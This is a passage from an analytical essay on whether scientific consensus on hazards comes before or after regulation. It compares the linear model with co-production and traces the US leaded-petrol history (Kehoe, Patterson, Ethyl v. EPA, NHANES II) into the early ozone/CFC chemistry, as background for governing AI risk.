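# How scientific consensus on hazards forms before and after regulation, and what this means for AI risk

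## What scientific consensus means and how it is thought to relate to regulation

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. Governments often appeal to it when they regulate a hazard, and opponents of regulation often reply that the experts do not yet agree. Some scholars describe regulation as following once scientists have settled the facts. Others hold that making rules, with the research and argument that surround it, helps scientists reach agreement. Both views can be checked against the long and well-dated histories of leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals and acid rain. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), whose risks experts disagree about. In 2025 the United Nations created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts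 (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*).

### Consensus, assessments and binding rules

Scientific consensus is agreement on a specific claim rather than on a whole subject. Velasco and colleagues treat it as the result of a long examination of evidence, in which researchers repeat one another's studies and several methods and disciplines converge on the same answer. One of their examples is genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, the World Health Organization and national academies endorsed the view that approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones. The public dispute continued, but it was often about ethics, economics and governance, on which toxicologists have no special authority.

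An assessment is an organised expert review of existing evidence, written for decision-makers. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, add two conditions that distinguish it from ordinary advice. The process must be formal enough for an outsider to tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The result must also be public, which excludes a scientist's private advice to a minister. The definition does not require consensus. An assessment panel, the experts appointed to write or oversee the review, may find that the field agrees, is split, or agrees on some points but not others.

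A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty obligation that firms or states must obey, which excludes voluntary pledges. Scientific assessment can be kept separate from making such rules, as it is at the United Nations radiation committee, UNSCEAR. The General Assembly set up the committee in 1955 to review evidence on the sources and effects of ionising radiation, and it has no power to set or enforce standards. Other bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its reviews to write safety standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving the committee's scientific authority for nearly seven decades, but concede that it can be slow to respond to new issues. A single committee with a narrow subject is also weak evidence that the same approach would work elsewhere.

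### Four questions about a hazard

Consensus on a hazard can concern whether it exists, what causes it, how large it is, or what a remedy would cost. Experts can agree on some of these questions and disagree widely on others, so saying "the science is settled" means little unless the speaker specifies which question is settled.

Suppose a wood preservative seeps into the drinking water of a country of 50 million people. Workers who make it absorb 1,000 units a day, and one in ten of them eventually develops kidney disease. The public absorbs one unit a day. Toxicologists agree that the chemical damages kidneys and comes from treated timber. Nobody can measure the risk at one unit directly, because the extra cases would be too few to detect among the ordinary ones, so the experts have to extrapolate from the workers.

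One group assumes that risk is proportional to dose. A thousandth of the dose would then carry a thousandth of the risk, or 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 people would fall ill. A rival group thinks the body clears small doses more efficiently, so that risk is proportional to the dose raised to the power of four-thirds. A thousandth of the dose would then carry a ten-thousandth of the risk, and 500 people would fall ill. Both curves pass through the workers' data.

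| Question | Proportional risk | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Yes | Yes |
| What causes it? | The preservative | The preservative |
| How large is it? | 5,000 cases | 500 cases |
| What would a ban cost? | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost per case avoided | $40,000 | $400,000 |

A government willing to spend $100,000 to prevent a case would ban the preservative on the higher estimate but not on the lower one. If a cheap substitute cut the cost of the ban to $20 million, each case avoided would cost $4,000 or $40,000, and the government would have reason to act whichever group was right. The tenfold disagreement would remain, but it would no longer affect the decision. A regulator would therefore sometimes learn more from better evidence about the price of substitutes than from another decade of toxicology.

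### The linear model and co-production

According to the linear model, scientists first reach agreement and policy then follows from it. Grundmann sets out the steps in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. Basic researchers arrive at a true description of some part of the world without considering its use. Others turn that description into applied knowledge about a particular problem, and engineers, firms or politicians then put it into practice. Adherents of the model assume that the knowledge is unambiguous and that decision makers will change course when they receive it. If decision makers do not, adherents look for a barrier, such as ignorance or a vested interest.

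The best argument for keeping to this order is that a scientific consensus is easier to trust when scientists reach it independently. *Formalization and separation* (Sundqvist, Bohlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the position of the political scientist Peter Haas, who holds that scientists should set their research agenda and reach consensus apart from policymakers, and only then begin to talk to them. If the two groups connect too early, political disagreement feeds scientific disagreement, and the scientists lose the independence that made their consensus valuable. Haas is recommending this order and thinks that events commonly depart from it, so a history in which regulation came early would count against the linear model as a description without refuting him. Sundqvist and colleagues raise a practical objection to his advice. Policymakers pay more attention to people they know and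 trust, and scientists familiar with the policy world are likely to explain themselves better to it, so strict separation can make policymakers less likely to listen to scientists.

Co-production is the view that scientific agreement and regulation shape each other as they develop. The term covers much more than hazards. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, uses it to mean that the ways people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". She rejects both the idea that scientific knowledge simply mirrors nature and the idea that it is a by-product of political interests.

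The strongest argument for co-production is that experts who advise on a hazard cannot rely on facts alone. Somebody has to decide who bears the burden of proof, what counts as reasonable evidence of damage and how much weight a worst case deserves. Grundmann notes that scientists in the ozone controversy made such judgements however hard they tried to stick to the facts. Rules can also change the available evidence. A rule may create a market for substitutes whose price had been guesswork, pay for monitoring stations, or require firms to measure their emissions. A manufacturer that has started selling a substitute also has less reason to pay for research that casts doubt on the hazard.

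The two accounts imply different sequences of events. If the linear model is right, regulators wait to adopt the first binding rule until experts broadly agree that the hazard exists and on its cause and rough size. Later research fills in detail. If co-production is right, regulators adopt the rule while experts only partly agree, and agreement then grows, in part because of the rule.

Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complex events, and disclaims any predictive power for it. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to test the idea, because a historian can describe almost any sequence of events as mutual influence. Agreement that grew after a rule might have grown anyway, so the case for co-production becomes persuasive only when someone can trace the later agreement to something specific that the rule did. Critics of the linear model, among them Grundmann (2018)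 in *Ozone and climate governance*, have an easier task, because a single well-documented rule that preceded consensus is enough to show that the model does not always hold.

### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator who acts before experts agree may be responding to a false alarm, a hazard that later turns out to be absent or trivial, while one who waits may miss a real hazard. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. They count a case as a false negative if early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

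The standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a regulator requires before acting. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards, and only better evidence reduces both.

The standard of proof for a rule might sensibly depend on how its cost compares with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a rule costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real, and prevents harm worth *H* if it is. If the probability that the hazard is real is *p*, the rule prevents harm worth *pH* on average, so it is worth having when *p* is greater than *C/H*. The higher estimate for the wood preservative, 5,000 cases at $100,000 each, makes *H* $500 million. A ban that costs $20 million is then worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent, while one that costs $400 million needs a probability above 80 per cent. By this calculation, requiring 95 per cent certainty makes sense only when a rule costs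 nearly as much as the harm it would prevent.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting a year for more research does little harm if the damage is slow and reversible, but a lot if the pollutant accumulates. The formula also takes *p* and *H* as given, when these may be what the experts dispute. But it explains why two people who interpret the evidence the same way can disagree about whether there is "enough" of it.

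Legislatures sometimes write the standard of proof into law. Grundmann recounts that in the Clean Air Act of 1977 the US Congress declared "a reasonable expectation" of harm sufficient for action to protect the ozone layer, without conclusive proof. Industry argued that the computer models were too uncertain to justify controls. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone answered at a congressional hearing that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could as easily be double the predicted size as half of it.

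The precautionary principle is built on a low standard of proof for grave harms. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive action. The version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 adds that the measures should be cost-effective. Stronger versions require the maker of a product to show that it is safe. Many laws and constitutions now include the principle. Gee's *More or less precaution?* describes an intense public and scientific debate about it in the European Union, above all in France.

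Much of that debate is about which error is more common. Critics of the principle expect its wide use to produce many false alarms, often driven by unwarranted public fear. Gee holds that missed hazards are generally the more common error in the health and environmental sciences. Statistical convention gives one reason to believe him, since researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that is not there but often plan their studies with a 20 per cent chance of overlooking one that is. Case histories are harder to use as evidence. Hansen and Tickner observe that most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are missed hazards, but reports about early warnings and late responses would naturally contain more of those, so the tally does not show how common each error is in general.

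Precaution also makes it harder to decide between the linear model and co-production. A legislature may have passed a rule before consensus only because it chose to act on incomplete evidence. Such a rule contradicts the linear model, but it does not show that regulation helped create the consensus that followed.

### What makes an assessment influential

Expert consensus affects a decision only if decision-makers take it into account. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) identifies three qualities that lead people to use expert information, and many later studies of assessments have adopted them.

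- **Salience** is relevance to a choice that somebody actually faces. A farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Information can also lack salience because it arrives too early or too late.
- **Credibility** is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy in the eyes of the user. Most users cannot check the science, so they judge by proxies such as who took part, which organisation was in charge and whether it has been right before.
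- **Legitimacy** is the perceived fairness of the process. People ask whether the assessors treated their interests and circumstances with respect, and who chose the participants.

All three qualities are judgements that users make, so one government can find an assessment credible while another doubts it. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must pass a threshold on each quality, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists were involved.

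Efforts to strengthen one quality often weaken another. When officials help frame the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Organisers who exclude sceptics to protect credibility may lose legitimacy. One way to avoid this is to separate the tasks in time, as the US National Assessment of Climate Change did. It began with regional groups of interested parties, who helped set the agenda, and left the more selective expert analysis until later.

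The evidence for this scheme comes from case studies in areas such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. Clark and colleagues say they aimed to explore propositions, not to test hypotheses. The reasoning may also be circular, since anyone who looks back at an ignored assessment can usually find a quality it lacked. The three terms are more reliable as a list of things that can go wrong than as a formula for influence. Clark and colleagues also came to think that they had started by studying the wrong thing. In almost every case, the published report had less influence than the months or years that scientists, officials and other interested parties spent gathering data and arguing with one another. That finding fits co-production better than the linear model, in which one side delivers a report to the other.

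### Two dates for each case

For leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals and acid rain, the comparison is between what experts agreed on at the date of the first binding rule and what they agreed on ten years later. It covers the existence of the hazard, its cause, its size and the cost of a remedy. Broad agreement on the first three at the earlier date would support the linear model. If agreement on them was limited at that date and grew over the next decade, partly because of the rule, that would support co-production.

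The ten-year interval is a convention, long enough for new measurements to arrive and short enough that many of the same experts are still active. Hindsight is a greater problem. People who know how a dispute ended tend to remember the winning side as the consensus of the time, so what experts wrote before the rule is better evidence than what they recalled afterwards. Whatever dates are chosen, these histories cannot show how often early regulation responds to a false alarm, because all three hazards proved to be real.

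## Leaded petrol in the United States, 1923 to 1996

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that prevents engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect in the early 1920s, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that processed the additive, five died in late October 1924 and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes how newspapers then uncovered earlier deaths at DuPont and General Motors sites.

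After this, it was clear that concentrated tetraethyl lead was deadly, but much less clear whether the thinly spread lead dust from car exhaust would harm the public.

### The 1925 conference and the 1926 report

The US Bureau of Mines was already studying exhaust, but few critics trusted the study. General Motors was paying for it, and by August 1924 the contract allowed the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, to approve papers before publication. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that the danger to the public was remote. Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on lead, asked for a new investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion". New York City and several other cities and states banned leaded petrol.

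On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. Company speakers argued that the additive saved oil, that all progress carried some risk and that careless workers had poisoned themselves. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted manufacturers to prove such a product harmless before selling it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Hamilton doubted that any precaution could protect the general public, because nobody can control conditions across a country the way an owner can inside a factory.

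Most of the public health officials present thought it unfair to ban the additive without firm proof that it harmed people, though many wanted more tests. Ethyl suspended sales that month. The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of seven experts and pay for its research entirely from public funds.

The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio, of whom 134 drove or serviced vehicles that ran on leaded petrol, 57 did similar jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations governed its distribution and use.

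A study of this size could not have ruled out a serious public hazard. Even if none of the 134 exposed men had fallen ill, the true rate of illness among such men could have been as high as about 2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The study also included no children, only men who were healthy enough to work and had been exposed for at most about two years. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease from even the slight storage of lead it had observed, and that wider use of leaded petrol might create conditions unlike those it had studied. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

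That public research never took place. Ethyl resumed sales in 1926, and its medical consultant, Robert Kehoe, advised that the industry should pay for further studies under the supervision of the Public Health Service. A provisional finding that its authors expected to revisit became the basis for nearly half a century of use.

### Kehoe's argument

In 1924 General Motors hired Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the poisonings. He became the most influential American authority on lead, and his argument for leaded petrol had four steps.

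1. **Lead is natural.** It occurs in soil, plants and animals, so people have always absorbed some. Kehoe found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in the inhabitants of a Mexican village far from any traffic.
2. **The body balances it.** Kehoe measured what volunteers took in and excreted. In most cases, he concluded, the two amounts became equal, so lead would not go on accumulating.
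3. **Harm begins only above a threshold.** He put the threshold for young children at about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He judged air safe up to about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, when city air contained roughly one.
4. **Critics must show the data.** Kehoe told the 1925 conference that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that an actual hazard existed. Until then, he said, nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion".

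Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that the last step did most to protect the industry, because some uncertainty always remains and the industry controlled most of the research. The earlier steps also had gaps. A person can excrete as much lead as they absorb and still have an unsafe amount in their body, just as a bath with the tap running and the drain open can stay at a steady level that is too high. Kehoe also defined poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so his threshold did not account for damage too subtle for a doctor to diagnose.

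A more basic fault in his measurements was that neither of his comparison groups could show how much lead a human body contains without pollution. The "unexposed" factory workers breathed the air of a plant that handled tetraethyl lead. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the Mexican villagers ate from glazed pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had found lead in their dishes but dismissed its importance.

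These errors lasted partly because almost nobody else had the money to check them. The lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of its research and paid all of his salary except the one dollar a year that came from the university. He also became Ethyl's medical director. As evidence of his authority, he told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that manufacturers and distributors of the additive had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population.

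For about four decades most specialists accepted that leaded petrol was safe for the public. Their agreement lacked the independent replication that Velasco and colleagues expect of a consensus. One laboratory supplied much of the evidence, and its funder sold the product. Someone relying on expert agreement in 1960 would have wrongly concluded that leaded petrol was safe.

### Patterson separates "typical" from "natural"

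The first effective challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the laboratory kept contaminating his samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, which let him measure traces of lead that other researchers could not distinguish from contamination in their own laboratories.

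In a 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, Patterson argued that Kehoe and others had confused two meanings of a "normal" lead level: the typical level found in people, and the natural level they would have if nobody mined, smelted or burned lead. He estimated from the geochemistry of rocks, water and air that the typical American carried at least 100 times the natural amount. He put the natural concentration in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about 1/2,000 of the level in cities.

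Later research supports the scale of his estimate. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that leaded petrol, at the peak of its use, raised the concentration of lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the expected natural level.

Patterson's finding removed the first step of Kehoe's argument, but an unnatural exposure can still be harmless. Kehoe reviewed the manuscript and recommended publication, partly so that readers could see Patterson's faults. He suggested that human physiology was flexible enough to cope with the extra lead. Patterson answered that poisoning is one end of a continuum, so lower doses probably cause damage that doctors cannot easily detect or trace to lead. He had good biological reasons for this view but little direct evidence of illness.

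That gap limited how far regulators could use his work. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first federal health rule on leaded petrol, thought Patterson was probably right. But in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), they explain that they could not translate his findings into a limit in grams per gallon. They also feared that a successful attack on one famous scientist would bring down the whole rule.

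### Two federal rules in 1973

In 1970 Congress allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health" or would impair equipment that controls other pollutants. The EPA used both grounds to regulate lead in petrol.

The first rule, issued in January 1973, was meant to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to new cars to meet limits on carbon monoxide and smog-forming gases. Lead stops converters working, so the EPA required petrol stations to make at least one unleaded grade generally available by July 1974. Unleaded petrol could contain no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded petrol. Engineers could demonstrate the damage to a converter on a test bench, and the rule would have made sense even if lead were harmless to people.

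The second rule reduced lead in the remaining petrol to protect health, and it was much harder to justify. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation that predicted the lead in people's blood from the lead in the air. Industry and independent scientists criticised the equation because people also absorb lead from food, paint and dust. The agency sent seven questions to the scientific community, dropped the equation and proposed a modified rule in January 1973. It now based its case on total exposure. Lead from exhaust settled in street dust, small children put dirty hands and objects in their mouths, and some of the lead entered their blood.

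Preparing the rule also led to more research. The replies to the seven questions brought in new data, and the EPA helped organise a conference on low-level lead poisoning in October 1973. EPA staff cited several of the conference papers in their final health assessment a few weeks later. Also in October, a court acting on a motion from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA announced the final rule on 28 November. It required refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all the petrol each refiner produced.

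Other parts of the government disagreed with the EPA about the science. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. His department and the departments of commerce and transportation opposed the rule. Many public health specialists thought that paint in decaying houses was the real problem and worried that a campaign against petrol would draw money away from dealing with it. A National Academy of Sciences panel, which had left Patterson out, reported in 1972 that there was no conclusive evidence that low concentrations of lead in air raised blood lead.

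Experts also disputed the cost. The EPA (1973) estimated that the health rule would cost the oil industry up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Opponents of the rule warned that losing lead could threaten as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson report that only one refinery, a small and old one, was said to have closed because of the lead rules.

### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*: acting before proof of harm

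Additive makers and refiners challenged the health rule in the federal appeals court in Washington and at first won, when two of three judges set it aside in December 1974. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the decision required the EPA to show that lead from cars added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The EPA could meet this test for few pollutants that have several sources.

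The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976) began with the word "endanger" in the law. He reasoned that a danger need not end in injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Congress had therefore allowed the EPA to act before harm occurred.

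Ethyl replied that harm should at least be probable. Wright disagreed, arguing that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so either a small chance of grave harm or a large chance of lesser harm may justify a rule. Deciding how much risk is "significant" therefore takes a policy judgement as well as findings of fact. Wright's reasoning resembles the comparison of *pH* with *C* in the first section, although he was defining danger and did not weigh it against cost.

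Wright also rejected Ethyl's claim that the agency could regulate lead from petrol only if that lead was dangerous "in and of itself". If air and food each contributed 30 micrograms to a person's blood, neither would be dangerous alone, but together they would reach 60, a level at which some people show symptoms. Under Ethyl's test, the agency could never regulate either source.

The opinion explains why conclusive proof was unavailable. The feared effects might appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and no one had yet lived a whole life around heavy traffic. Lead was everywhere, so researchers could not find an unexposed population for comparison. They also could not say with confidence how much of the lead came from petrol, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get an answer sooner.

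The court considered only whether the EPA had a rational basis for its decision, not whether the agency's scientists were right. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Wright remarked that it contained support for almost any conclusion. He added that the court might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, and the phasedown went into effect while the science was still in dispute.

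### Evidence from teeth

By the early 1970s doctors agreed that severe lead poisoning could damage a child's brain, but they disagreed about whether lead harmed children who had absorbed less of it and seemed well. Blood tests were a poor measure of how much lead a child had absorbed, because they mainly reflect recent exposure and a child may have absorbed the most lead years earlier.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, measured lead in children's milk teeth, because dentine stores lead as a tooth grows. For a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, he and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,335 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston. They gave detailed psychological tests to 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Average IQ was about 102 in the high-lead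 group and 107 in the low-lead group. A gap of roughly four points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as parents' education and mothers' IQ. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated the behaviour of more than 2,000 of the children, and the share with poor ratings rose steadily with tooth lead.

A loss of four IQ points would be hard to notice in one child but would matter across a country. On a standard IQ scale, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. If the whole distribution moved down by four points, that share would rise to about 4.2 per cent.

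Families with more lead in their homes differ from other families in many ways, and the study's adjustments may have missed some of them. Tooth lead also does not show whether the metal came from paint, food or petrol, so although the study made the hazard behind the petrol rule look more serious, it left open how much of that hazard came from cars. The lead industry later tried and failed to discredit Needleman's findings, and further studies confirmed that low doses impair intelligence and behaviour.

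### Evidence from blood

The best evidence about cars came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), which the government had not designed to evaluate the rule. The survey examined a representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980 and tested the blood lead of nearly 10,000 of them. The CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that average blood lead fell 36.7 per cent in four years, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. It fell in both sexes and in every racial and age group. The amount of lead used in petrol also fell over this period, and the two declines tracked each other closely.

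This result conflicted with what the additive makers had told the EPA, which was that airborne lead contributed a negligible amount to people's exposure and that children's lead poisoning came from paint. If they were right, reducing lead in petrol should have left the national average for blood lead almost unchanged. There had been no national effort to strip old paint from houses that could explain a fall among both adults and children.

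But two things that decline over the same four years will correlate even if neither affects the other. The survey teams also tested different people in different places over time, so the fall in blood lead could have reflected a change in who was sampled. The CDC found that season, region, income, urban residence, laboratory error and chance did not explain the fall. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the full analysis in 1983. They put the fall at about 37 per cent and judged that changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it.

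EPA economists then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) used CDC screening records and data from cities including Chicago and New York to examine whether lead levels changed in petrol before they changed in blood, and whether more lead in petrol went with more lead in blood. For Chicago they also compared children with and without a lead-paint hazard at home, which bore directly on the industry's main alternative explanation, that the lead came from paint.

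An experiment around Turin in Italy avoided the problem of parallel trends by tracing lead from petrol into people's blood. Refiners supplied the region with petrol containing lead from the Broken Hill mine in Australia, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes. According to LEAD Action News, the Broken Hill signature fell by 30 per cent after 1979, which suggests that petrol supplied about that share of the lead in residents' bodies.

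The Italian and American figures do not match exactly. If petrol caused the whole American decline, it must have supplied more than 37 per cent of blood lead in 1976, because plenty of leaded petrol was still on sale in 1980. Americans may have absorbed more lead from traffic than Italians. The Turin method would also have missed older petrol lead in soil and lead in food from other regions. But some of the American decline may have had other causes, and Bridbord and Hanson accept that reductions in lead from food and paint contributed.

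International data mostly support the same conclusion. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1999 review of 17 studies on five continents, which found a median correlation of 0.94 between blood lead and lead in petrol. It adds 38 more reports and again finds that blood lead declined in the countries that removed lead from petrol. In Christchurch, New Zealand, however, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead content of petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai, the lead content halved but blood lead hardly changed, probably because people were burning about twice as much petrol. Overall, the evidence is very strong that petrol was a major source of lead in blood, but weaker on its exact share.

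### The 1985 rule and the 1996 ban

The industry kept fighting the phasedown. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group that campaigned against leaded petrol, lists attempts to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The blood survey made a reversal much harder, because officials who wanted to relax the limits had to explain why blood lead would not rise again.

By 1985 the limit on lead was 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In March the EPA announced that it would fall to 0.50 grams in July and to 0.10 grams in January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues had made the economic case. They used a computer model of the refining industry to estimate what it would cost to raise octane by other means. They then put a value on lower medical bills, less remedial schooling, cleaner air and longer-lasting spark plugs and exhaust systems.

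Part of the benefit came from reducing a problem that the 1973 rules had created. Leaded petrol was cheaper to make, and a 1983 survey found that drivers were putting it into about 15.5 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded, which ruined their catalytic converters. With almost no lead in any petrol, using the wrong kind would do less damage.

New research linked lead to high blood pressure in men, which implied that reducing exposure could prevent many heart attacks and strokes. The EPA declined to rely on this research until other scientists had had more time to review it, and Schwartz and colleagues calculated the rule's net benefits both with and without it. The older evidence was enough to justify the rule. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reported the agency's prediction that the rule would spare 172,000 children from adverse health effects in 1986 alone. In a later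 review of 15 of its cost-benefit studies, the EPA credited the recommendation for stricter lead limits with a $6.7 billion increase in net benefits, the largest of the 15.

A complete ban took longer because some older engines might have needed lead to protect their valve seats from wear. Congress prohibited leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996. That January the EPA (1996) removed the remaining paperwork requirements, including "unleaded fuel only" labels on new cars.

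### The four questions in 1973 and 1985

| Question | 1973 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Agreed at high doses; disputed at the levels most people carried | Broad agreement that lower doses harm children |
| What causes it? | Agreed that petrol supplied most lead in air; disputed whether this mattered much for blood | Strong evidence that petrol was a major source of blood lead |
| How large is it? | No reliable estimate | Estimates of the number of children affected; effects on adults still uncertain |
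| What would a remedy cost? | EPA estimate of up to $75 million; industry warnings of refinery closures | Detailed refinery model; some doubt about older engines |

The EPA adopted the health rule before experts agreed on petrol's contribution to blood lead or the number of people it harmed. The agency had suggestive research, and nobody disputed that lead is a poison, but the federal health department rejected its main conclusion. Adopting the rule despite this disagreement is hard to reconcile with the linear model.

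The rules then helped to produce some of the missing evidence. NHANES II could reveal the effect of leaded petrol only because the amount of lead in petrol was changing. The health rule, which took effect only in 1976, caused only part of that change. Drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol as they bought new cars with catalytic converters, and the survey could not separate the two causes. Some of the later agreement did not depend on regulation. The teeth Needleman studied recorded exposure from before the phasedown, and the Turin experiment would have worked without any American rule.

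Regulation had a slower effect on what researchers could learn about small doses. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 per cent of American children aged one to five had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to Angrand and colleagues. Bridbord and Hanson, who slightly overstate this as virtually every child, argue that nobody could have identified harm near that level before the phasedown. By the early 1990s the share was below 5 per cent, and researchers could compare large numbers of children who had little lead with the rest.

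## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 1992

Unlike lead, which everyone in the petrol dispute agreed was a poison, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had passed every ordinary safety test. These industrial gases do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam. Scientists then proposed that CFCs threatened the sparse ozone in the stratosphere, many kilometres overhead. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

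### The 1974 hypothesis

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, set out the hypothesis in *Nature* in June 1974. Most gases break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain. CFCs do neither, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere. There they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

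Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine. Because the chlorine is a catalyst and isn't used up in these reactions, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

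Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had proposed the chlorine chain reaction a year earlier, while studying rocket exhaust. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) explains that scientists at the time thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. Molina and Rowland found a large and growing source of it.

Some CFCs have an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years. If all emissions of such a gas stopped today, about 60 per cent of it would still be in the air 50 years later. A government that waited for measurable damage before acting would therefore face that damage for decades.

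In 1974 all this was a deduction from theory and a few laboratory measurements. Researchers had paid so little attention to the stratosphere that some called it the "ignorosphere", according to Rowlands's history of the ozone and climate negotiations, *International Regime Formation*. A US federal task force reported in June 1975 that nobody had seriously challenged the hypothesis and that there was cause for concern. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, correctly replied in 1979 that no one had ever detected any loss of ozone and that every figure came from a computer model built on uncertain assumptions.

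### Four estimates in eight years

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the federal government, made four estimates of how much ozone would be lost in the distant future, after CFCs had built up in the atmosphere.

| Report | Estimated eventual loss | What had changed in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2 to 20 per cent, most likely 6 to 7.5 | Chemists had realised that chlorine nitrate holds some chlorine in a harmless form |
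| 1979 | 16.5 per cent | A new measurement implied that the stratosphere contained more hydroxyl |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent | Further measurements implied that other reactions removed hydroxyl faster |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent | Chemists revised several reaction rates again |

Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule, breaks up hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine to attack ozone. The 1979 estimate rose because laboratory work had shown that nitric oxide reacts with another hydrogen compound to produce hydroxyl much faster than chemists had assumed. By 1982 they had found that nitric acid and related compounds remove hydroxyl faster than they had thought, so the estimate fell.

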